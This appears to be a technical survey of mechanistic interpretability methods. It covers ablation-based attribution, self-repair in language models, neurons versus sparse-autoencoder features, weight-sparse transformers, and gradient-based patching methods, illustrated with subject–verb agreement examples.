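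Total time falls by a smaller factor than the number of runs, because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on the text classifier and five times as fast on the image model.

The same procedure works for anything that researchers can remove, including training data. Butler and colleagues used results from 300,000 image classifiers that an earlier project had trained, each on a random half of 50,000 pictures. For 60 test pictures, they looked for training pictures with a joint influence. Some were near-duplicates, whose joint influence was smaller than the sum of their separate influences. Others belonged to different classes and together helped to place the boundary between them. The researchers judged these groups mainly by looking at the pictures. Retraining a large language model 300,000 times would be too expensive for anyone.

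For internal components, they studied attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for the athlete sentence. They took the 96 heads in three layers at a time and switched off 5,000 random subsets of them, each time measuring the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. Each ablation took about 1.7 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor, so all 5,000 took roughly two and a half hours.

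They then used the results to choose which heads to remove. On 111 new questions, the pruned model was more accurate than one pruned by a method that gives each head a fixed share. Heads in the first three layers contributed mostly independently. Interactions mattered more in later layers, and most were between heads in the same layer. Scoring heads one at a time is therefore riskier in later layers than in early ones, at least on this task.

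The experiment measured accuracy over many questions, so its results describe a skill rather than the cause of one answer. It also switched each head off at every position simultaneously. A researcher explaining "does" could use the same method with the logit difference on a single prompt, and each run would require less computation. Butler and colleagues generally used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* runs for *n* items. At the upper end, testing all 1,024 heads in the model together would take about 82,000 runs.

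### Self-repair

In the opening-year example, the second passage stays the same when the first is removed. Inside a model, removing one unit also changes what later units do, and they often make up for part of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

To measure self-repair, researchers compare two effects. A unit's direct effect is the amount that its own addition to the residual stream contributes to the final score. Its total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate it and let the rest of the model respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

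*self-repair = change in the score − change in the unit's direct effect.*

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model made up for three fifths of the loss.

Researchers had already noticed backup heads in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar behavior in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect of this ablation to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since later layers would also lose information. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In their examples, ablating one attention layer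 made a later one, layer 20, contribute substantially more to the answer.

Late MLP layers also compensated when an attention layer stopped supporting the leading answer. They lowered that answer's score in the intact model, and lowered it less once the support was gone. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, can't explain this because the model was trained without it.

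Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens of the training data of Pythia-1B, a research model with one billion parameters. They also tested several other model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the repair was incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that the average is a poor guide to any single output. Later parts of the model might compensate for almost nothing when a head was ablated on one token, yet overcompensate for the same head on another, so that ablating it improved the prediction.

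They attributed possibly 30% of the repair to the rescaling of the residual stream before the model computes the scores. When a head pushes the stream in the same direction as the rest of the model, removing it makes the numbers in the stream smaller overall, so rescaling enlarges what is left. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the rescaling 2% stronger. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other unit has changed its output.

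This matters less for a small logit difference. If "does" leads "do" by 3 and the head supplies 0.5 of that, removing the head reduces the lead to 2.5 × 1.02 = 2.55. The loss is 0.45, close to the head's direct effect of 0.5. This is another reason to compare two tokens instead of tracking one score.

Another part of the repair came from a few MLP neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

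### Do backups switch on, or are they already working?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair in GPT-2 small by removing the three name movers from the John and Mary task. With the model intact, the right name led the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the name movers reduced the lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

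They call such backups dormant, and prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit under any method that scores units one by one in the intact model. The eight heads weren't perfectly dormant, since they contributed 0.57 before Gong and colleagues removed anything. Their contribution grew step by step as the team removed more of the name movers.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nothing switches on. They had four models with seven to nine billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually moved these neurons' activations from the value on a true statement to the value on a matching false one, or the reverse, instead of deleting the neurons. At each step they measured how much various later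 units contributed.

An emergency backup should do nothing special until the signal falls below some level, and then jump into action. The later units instead changed in nearly a straight line:

*unit's contribution = a constant + slope × strength of the core signal.*

Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call 52 of these counterweights, because their support for the verdict rose as the core signal weakened. The other 16 passed the signal on and weakened along with it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variation in results at the strengths in between, depending on the model. On the John and Mary sentences, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

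On this view, some units always oppose the core neurons, and weakening the core neurons weakens that opposition too. The apparent repair therefore comes from a mechanism that was already active before the ablation. Stronger rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two results may not conflict, because replacing one activation value with another does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, and Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between scores.

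The gradual growth Gong and colleagues saw fits this account, but the evidence for it is narrow. Ahmad and colleagues mainly used one true-or-false task with a one-word answer, and they chose later units whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth. Units elsewhere may respond more abruptly.

Their work also matters for choosing an ablation, because zero ablation, mean ablation and patching weaken a neuron's signal by different amounts, which vary from prompt to prompt. If the response is proportional to how much the signal is weakened, some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair may come from ablations of unequal strength.

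### What researchers can do about it

The remedy that takes the least compute is to measure direct effects. One run of the model gives the direct effect of every unit, and later units don't compensate because nothing is removed. But only units at the last position have direct effects. In "The athlete that the managers like", nothing computed at "athlete" adds directly to the score of "does", so a list of direct effects would leave out the start of the route.

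Researchers can also ablate a unit while freezing suspected backups at their normal outputs. If the answer gets worse than it did with the ablation alone, the frozen units had been compensating. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, also freezing eight heads picked out by their method removed a further 0.90 of the lead. Each test takes only one extra run once the normal outputs are stored, but the researcher needs a list of suspected backups.

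Researchers can look for likely backup units by ablating units in groups. Testing every pair of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take 523,776 runs for one prompt. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, needs far fewer. It ablates a group already believed to be important, then ablates each remaining unit in turn and compares the damage with that from ablating the same unit in the intact model. Units that cause more damage when the group is also ablated are likely backups. The method takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, or 2,044 in total if the group contains three heads.

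In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score calculated from the intact model did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The result depended on removing the right group of heads, since the figure dropped to 40% when Gong and colleagues removed other trios that did similar damage.

The evidence from other settings is weaker. Twelve further tests covered four types of attention head but only two behaviours. The method's ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of them, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method chose improved an incomplete circuit more than random heads did. They also improved it more than the next most obvious heads for the task in five of the eight.

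Researchers without a starting group can make both a noising and a denoising map, which doubles the computation. Both maps can still miss a cause that is one of several alternatives and also works only in combination with another cause.

The amount of computation is manageable for attention heads but not for neurons. For the six-word athlete prompt, conditional co-ablation would need about 5.5 million runs to check every neuron activation against a single starting group.

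## Choosing the units: attention heads, neurons or learned features

That total is high because it counts every neuron. Researchers can shorten the search by choosing larger units. In Llama 3.1 8B, the athlete prompt has 6,144 attention-head outputs to test, and only 192 cases if the units are whole layers.

Large units do many jobs, though. A head in this model gathers 128 numbers at each position, enough to carry several kinds of information at once. The head that copies whether the subject is singular or plural from "athlete" to "like" may also copy the fact that the subject is a person, and in another sentence it may copy a name. Identifying the head therefore shows which positions information moved between, but not what the information was, and identifying only a layer, such as layer 20, is even less specific.

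A neuron is a much smaller part than an attention head, and because it always adds the same pattern at varying strength, researchers can state exactly what it contributed. Its activation is hard to interpret, though, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. For example, if a neuron responds to both plural nouns and job titles, a high activation at "managers" could be a response to either.

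To get units with clearer meanings, researchers train a second model that rewrites the activations as combinations of features, patterns that each ideally stand for one concept. A feature labeled "plural subject" is easier to understand than neuron 2,760 in layer 28. But the second model reproduces the first model's activations imperfectly, so an explanation built from its features partly describes the second model rather than the first.

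### Superposition

The main argument for learned features is the superposition hypothesis. Suppose that at some point in its calculation a model has only two numbers, and it needs to keep track of three features: whether the text is about sport, music or law. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

*sport = (1, 0), music = (−0.5, 0.87), law = (−0.5, −0.87).*

The state is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. A later part of the model detects a feature by multiplying the state by that feature's direction, number by number, adding up the results, and replacing the total with zero if it is negative.

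| The text is about | State | Sport reading | Music reading | Law reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sport | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sport and music | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present, but two together each come out at half strength, and three cancel completely. It is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together, which is plausible for language because most concepts are absent from most texts.

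Each of the two numbers depends on more than one feature. The first is 1 for sport and −0.5 for both music and law, and the second is positive for music and negative for law. A researcher who examined them one at a time would call both polysemantic. A list of thousands of numbers can hold far more directions than it has numbers, with nearly all of them close to perpendicular to each other, so they interfere much less than these three do.

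*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, describes a tiny network that Anthropic researchers trained to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons. Experiments of this kind showed that training can produce superposition, but not how common it is in large language models.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose the model above had only two features and placed them along the diagonals, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). They are at right angles and don't interfere, yet each number still responds to both features. Rotating the axes would be enough to separate them, whereas three features in two dimensions need more units than the model has dimensions.

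### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is the usual way of making that longer list. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give its standard form. Let *a* be the list of activations at one layer and position. For each feature *i*, the autoencoder computes a strength

*fᵢ = the larger of 0 and wᵢ · (a − b) + cᵢ,*

and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

*reconstruction = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.*

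Here *wᵢ* is the direction the autoencoder detects, *dᵢ* is the pattern it adds to the reconstruction when it detects that direction, and *b* and *cᵢ* are constants. Training adjusts all of these to make the reconstruction close to *a* while keeping most of the strengths at zero. The number of features, *m*, is usually several times the length of *a*. Zhang and Wang examined autoencoders with between 4,000 and 128,000 features.

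In the two-number example, an autoencoder that had learned the three directions, with its constants at zero, would reconstruct (1, 0) exactly, as sport at strength 1. Given (0.5, 0.87), the state for sport and music together, it would assign each a strength of 0.5 and reconstruct (0.25, 0.43). It would identify the right features but miss half of the state, and this missing half is the reconstruction error.

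In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. However, an autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations can contain serious errors. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the residual stream at a single layer with a reconstruction usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to convert worse prediction into an equivalent amount of computing power. The estimate also concerns autoencoders from 2024. Researchers can add the error back so that the model behaves normally, but part of the explanation is then a list of numbers that no feature accounts for.

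Researchers must also decide how many features the autoencoder can have. Zhang and Wang note that an autoencoder with too few features has to omit or merge concepts, while one with too many has unused features or several for the same concept. Enlarging an autoencoder often causes feature splitting, in which a single feature for sport, for example, is replaced by separate features for football, athletics and coaching. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on which autoencoder the researcher used.

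Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "athletes" is common enough to get its own feature. Because training favours using few features at once, that feature may also come to represent the plural. The general feature for plural nouns then stays off at "athletes" but still works on most other plural nouns. A researcher who tested only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the plural played no part in the output.

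Zhang and Wang also found that the most dominant features, those with the largest share of all feature activation on an input, were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. The ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation, and more than 30% in some autoencoders. Quality scores usually hide this problem by giving every feature equal weight, even though dominant features are likely to appear in an explanation of any output.

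Zhang and Wang still think neurons are the wrong units, because superposition mixes unrelated concepts in each one. An explanation made of neurons could therefore describe the calculation accurately without being meaningful to a person.

### The return to neurons

Arora and colleagues challenged this view in January 2026, reporting that circuits built from neurons were about as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders. In October and November, researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, made broader claims for neurons.

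These claims depend on a detail of how neurons work in Llama, Qwen and most other recent models. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, *g* and *u*, and its activation is

*activation = gate(g) × u,*

where the gate is near zero if *g* is well below zero and close to *g* if *g* is large. A strong activation can be positive or negative, depending on *u*, so the neuron can either add its pattern or subtract it. Different texts cause the two, and researchers often treat them as separate units, called poles.

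*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Three years earlier, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons they studied, even by their most generous measure. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, credits better tools and newer models for the change.

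The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits of the texts that activate each pole, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. It depends on the weakest activation the auditor counts. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An audit tool also reported unrelated functions for this neuron because it examined only the preceding text and did not detect that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

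The figure also depends on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop might reasonably count two jobs. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of the neurons that still look polysemantic.

Cammarata also disputes the early evidence for superposition, which came from image models. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector whose output seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination. The last layer of that network, InceptionV1, had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data,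 Cammarata found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is a strong argument about one image model, but it is less direct evidence about language models.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published a more detailed study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

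Weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret, matter little on average, but an average over many tokens can hide large effects on a few. Explaining why a model produced "does" still requires checking that the logit difference remains when the weak activations are removed.

To find out how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped the activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one with far more effect than the others. One neuron had a main group for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

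AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test fairly easy. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation token by token where it was strong, and replace the real values with the predictions. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

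*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the score of "John" when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel, and also when it is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron has the same effect in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged only by the texts that activate it.

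Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret the patterns that neurons add, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This result neither confirms nor contradicts Cammarata's 90%, because it is a share of cases rather than of neurons and concerns what neurons output rather than what activates them. Interpreting a neuron's output is also only half of a causal explanation. If a neuron made "John" more likely, a researcher still has to find out which earlier calculation activated it.

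Their results on facts are useful for tracing. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

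### When each kind of unit works better

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) directly compared neurons with learned features. The learned features came from transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate what an MLP layer does.

Many of the transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these near-copies produced 58% to 83% of all feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model. In early layers of the two models charted, the share was close to zero.

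They also retrained transcoders from different random starting points to see which features reappeared. Of about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. Of a million features, 22,000 had a match, and about half of those were neuron copies. Most of a transcoder's features therefore depend partly on the random starting point, so another researcher who trains one on the same model may get different features.

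Learned features were much better than neurons at picking out specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the unit that best detected each one. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on text that contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero, although it reached 20.1% in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons.

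In another test, a judge had to distinguish texts that activate one unit from texts that activate another. Neurons did about as well as learned features when the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but clearly worse when the texts came from the whole range of activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) also considers activation strength, linking concepts to particular ranges of a neuron's activation. Intervening only within the relevant range did much less harm to the model's other abilities than switching off the whole neuron.

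Keeping only the strongest neurons also preserved Gemma 3 4B's predictions better than a transcoder did, but only after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a correction for each pruned layer's output. Without this learned correction, the remaining neurons preserved the predictions poorly.

For the athlete sentence, these results favour using neurons in the late layers, where the model raises and lowers the scores of verbs. Learned features are more promising in the early layers or where the explanation depends on a specific phrase. With either unit, researchers still need attention heads to explain how information gets from "athlete" to "like".

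### Does the choice of text make neurons look clean?

A neuron can look simple if researchers test it on too narrow a range of text. If every sentence in a dataset tests subject–verb agreement, a neuron that responds to plural subjects and to chess notation will appear to respond only to plural subjects. According to Shone and Dunlap, researchers gave up on neurons partly because of a 2021 finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

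testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection to the Goodfire studies. The post proposes testing neurons on gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. These are sensible tests, because researchers most need explanations when a model does something unexpected.

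In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects which tokens the neurons in each expert process. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), another pseudonymous study, found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on those tokens. In two models, grouping the same tokens by similarity instead of by router made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The study didn't run this check on the Goodfire model, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not hold there.

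The same study also questions the figure of 320 neurons. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the Goodfire model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. They kept 7.8% of the routed neurons active on each token, but about 18% of all active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together, which is fairer, meant keeping 12% for the same 2.9% rise in loss. That is still a small minority, but across 23 models the number of neurons needed per token grew with model size, even as the share fell.

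Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream has to carry the output of every layer's neurons in a much shorter list of numbers, so it needs compression far more. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. If this is right, researchers can study neurons one at a time but should not try to interpret the individual numbers in the residual stream.

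### Training a model that is easier to trace

All of these methods analyze a model that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new models in which most of the weights, the parameters that connect one part to another, are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections is unlikely to take part in many unrelated calculations.

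Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary (dense) model with a similar loss.

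The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. There, that signal determines which mark comes next.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on longer lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting errors on new inputs is better evidence for their explanation than finding a small circuit alone.

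Gao and colleagues call weight-sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think the models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. They had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, even though they had chosen tasks that looked simple.

They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. The results are preliminary. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder, so reconstruction error becomes a problem again.

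In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) restricted the activations instead of the weights. They trained a five-layer model on simple stories and allowed only a few of its many MLP neurons to be active at once. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce an individual prediction. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, features that had been separate began to overlap. Fitting a calculation into fewer neurons can therefore cause superposition, at least in a very small language model.

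A small circuit that gives the right answers may still work differently from the full model. In 2026, a researcher repeated the weight-sparse experiments on simple English sentences and again found small, readable circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit got more than 95% of the answers right with only about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". Switching off the right combination of parts can evidently create a behaviour the full model didn't have.

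Some circuits for real tasks were wrong too. In sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be "her", to match the first name. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did this. They failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model still got about 81% of those sentences right.

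These experiments are evidence against the search method rather than against sparse weights. They also set the unused parts to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The rescaling of the residual stream, which also accounts for some self-repair, caused part of the problem. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at its normal values, the circuits became much larger, and they handled the same-gender sentences better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

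## Searching millions of units with gradients and learned masks

Patching is fast enough for large units but too slow for neurons. Suppose a computer can run Llama 3.1 8B on a 1,000-token prompt 100 times a second. To explain a single output token, patching the residual stream at each of 32 layers and 1,000 positions would take 32,000 runs, or about five minutes. The same prompt has about 459 million neuron activations, and patching them one by one would take about 53 days. A faster computer would shorten both times, but patching the neurons would still take 14,336 times as long.

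Researchers therefore estimate what most patches would do and carry out only the promising ones.

### Attribution patching

Suppose a neuron at "athlete" has an activation of 0.5 on "The athlete that the managers like" and 2.5 on "The athletes that the managers like". Patching would run the first prompt with 2.5 in place of 0.5 and measure the new logit difference between "does" and "do". But if the logit difference falls by 0.3 for every unit that the activation rises, and keeps falling at that rate, simple multiplication gives the answer: 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6. Attribution patching does this for every unit:

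*estimated effect = (activation on the changed prompt − activation on the original) × gradient.*

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation starts to move away from its original value. The formula is a first-order estimate, which means it assumes the logit difference keeps changing at that rate. When the activation is a list of numbers, such as the state of the residual stream, researchers do the multiplication separately for each number and add the results.

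Attribution patching is fast because one backward pass gives all the gradients. This pass starts from the logit difference and works back through the model one operation at a time, using the chain rule. Developers use the same procedure to adjust parameters during training. The method needs two ordinary runs, one on each prompt, and one backward pass, whether there are 100 units or 459 million. At the speed assumed above, that takes a fraction of a second.

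The estimate fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose part of the model computes *f(x) = min(x, 1)*, which rises with *x* up to 1 and then stays there. If *x* is 0 on the changed prompt and 2 on the original, the output differs by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Using the gradient at 0 instead gives an estimate of 2, twice the real effect.

Attention can level off in this way. A head that already puts 99% of its attention on "athlete" can hardly put more there, so a small change in how well the word matches has almost no effect. A large drop in the match might still shift attention to other words.

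Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, measured how much such errors matter by comparing the estimates with the results of exact patching on 100 pairs of John and Mary sentences. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates were practically unrelated to the real effects. Attribution patching also does badly on the residual stream. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, has blamed the size of the activations there and the way the model rescales them.

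### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one end with the average gradient between the two values. In the example, the gradient is 1 while *x* goes from 0 to 1 and 0 while it goes from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in *x*, which is 2, gives the correct answer of 1.

In practice, researchers calculate the gradient at a limited number of points. With five evenly spaced points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradient is 1 at two of them, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. The gradient at one point can't be worked out from the gradient at another, so every point needs its own run and backward pass. To get intermediate points, researchers blend the two prompts' starting lists of numbers, or blend the activations directly, and run the model on the mixtures.

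Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested how many points are enough, using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has 12 combinations of a model and a task, and the tasks include the John and Mary sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For each combination, an attribution method ranks the model's parts. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts, replaces the values of the rest with those from the changed prompt, and calculates faithfulness. The final score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and a random ranking gets about 0.25.

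When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP layers, integrated gradients averaged 0.82 with five points, 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty. Five points were evidently too few, and thirty were no better than ten.

A variant called expected gradients uses a single random point for each prompt and scored 1.31. It works because the errors average out over many prompts. In the *min(x, 1)* example, one random point is equally likely to give an estimate of 0 or 2, and only their average, 1, is right. Someone explaining a single output would still need several points.

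### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) uses one backward pass but changes how that pass handles nonlinear operations. For example, at *x* = 2, the output of *min(x, 1)* is half of *x*. If the backward pass holds that factor of one half fixed, it estimates that lowering *x* from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct.

RelP fixes three kinds of factor at their values on the original prompt:

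- **Normalisation.** The model rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- **Gating.** In Llama, a neuron's gate multiplies its input by a fraction between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. RelP treats the fraction as a constant.
- **Attention weights.** RelP assumes that a head would keep looking at the same words in the same proportions, so only the content it copies can change.

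One multiplication remains, because a neuron's activation is the product of its gate and a second number. If these are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, a total of 12 for an activation of 6. RelP halves both, so each gets 3. Without the halving, credit would double every time it passed through a neuron.

These changes affect only the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching for MLP outputs rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models with up to seven billion parameters and found large improvements for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but smaller ones for attention.

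Fixing the attention weights leaves out the effect a word can have by changing where a head attends. In the quotation-mark circuit of OpenAI's sparse model, for example, RelP would give the first neuron no credit for directing a later head's attention to the opening mark. Fixing the normalisation also leaves out some real effects, including the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling.

Fixed factors can also suggest effects that don't exist. If *x* moves from 2 to 1 in the example, *min(x, 1)* stays at 1, but the fixed-factor version, half of *x*, falls from 1 to 0.5. The trick is exact for comparisons with zero but can be wrong for others.

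The benchmark suggests that attention is the biggest problem. On whole heads and MLP layers, RelP averaged only 0.72, while a related method, AttnLRP, averaged 1.32 with the same number of passes. AttnLRP differs mainly in that it also passes credit through the attention weights. RelP's rules also depend on the model's design, so a new kind of layer may need a new rule.

### The subject–verb experiment

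RelP has been more successful with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues used it to choose the roughly 200 neurons that gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four kinds of sentence, they averaged every unit's scores over the 300 training pairs and tested the highest-scoring units on the other 40. One kind was the athlete sentence, and the simplest was just "The parents", followed by "are" or "is".

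Arora, Wu and colleagues wanted to know which units gave the smallest good circuits. Earlier studies had often treated the numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream as its neurons. In Llama, each MLP layer adds 4,096 of these output numbers, and each mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons. When the researchers instead measured the neurons' own activations, before the mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. Their explanation is that training favors keeping different jobs in different neurons because each neuron has its own gate, which the output numbers lack.

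This may help explain why neurons looked so poor in other comparisons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, about 100 learned features explained most of the behaviour on agreement sentences, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half.

With ten-point integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations in Llama were still somewhat larger than circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. RelP closed that gap with one backward pass instead of ten. It also improved results for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but it improved circuits of MLP features only slightly and circuits of residual-stream features not at all.

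If anything, the comparison favored the features, because a circuit could include an autoencoder's entire reconstruction error as a single unit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted their circuits in Pythia-70M.

Arora, Wu and colleagues also examined the positions and layers of the neurons in a 500-neuron circuit for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons were generally in the middle layers and responded to whether the noun was singular or plural. At "cars", the last word before the verb, they were in very late layers and responded to the form of the verb. This is consistent with the model representing the subject's number first at the subject and later at the end of the prompt, but a list of neurons doesn't show which attention heads moved it there.

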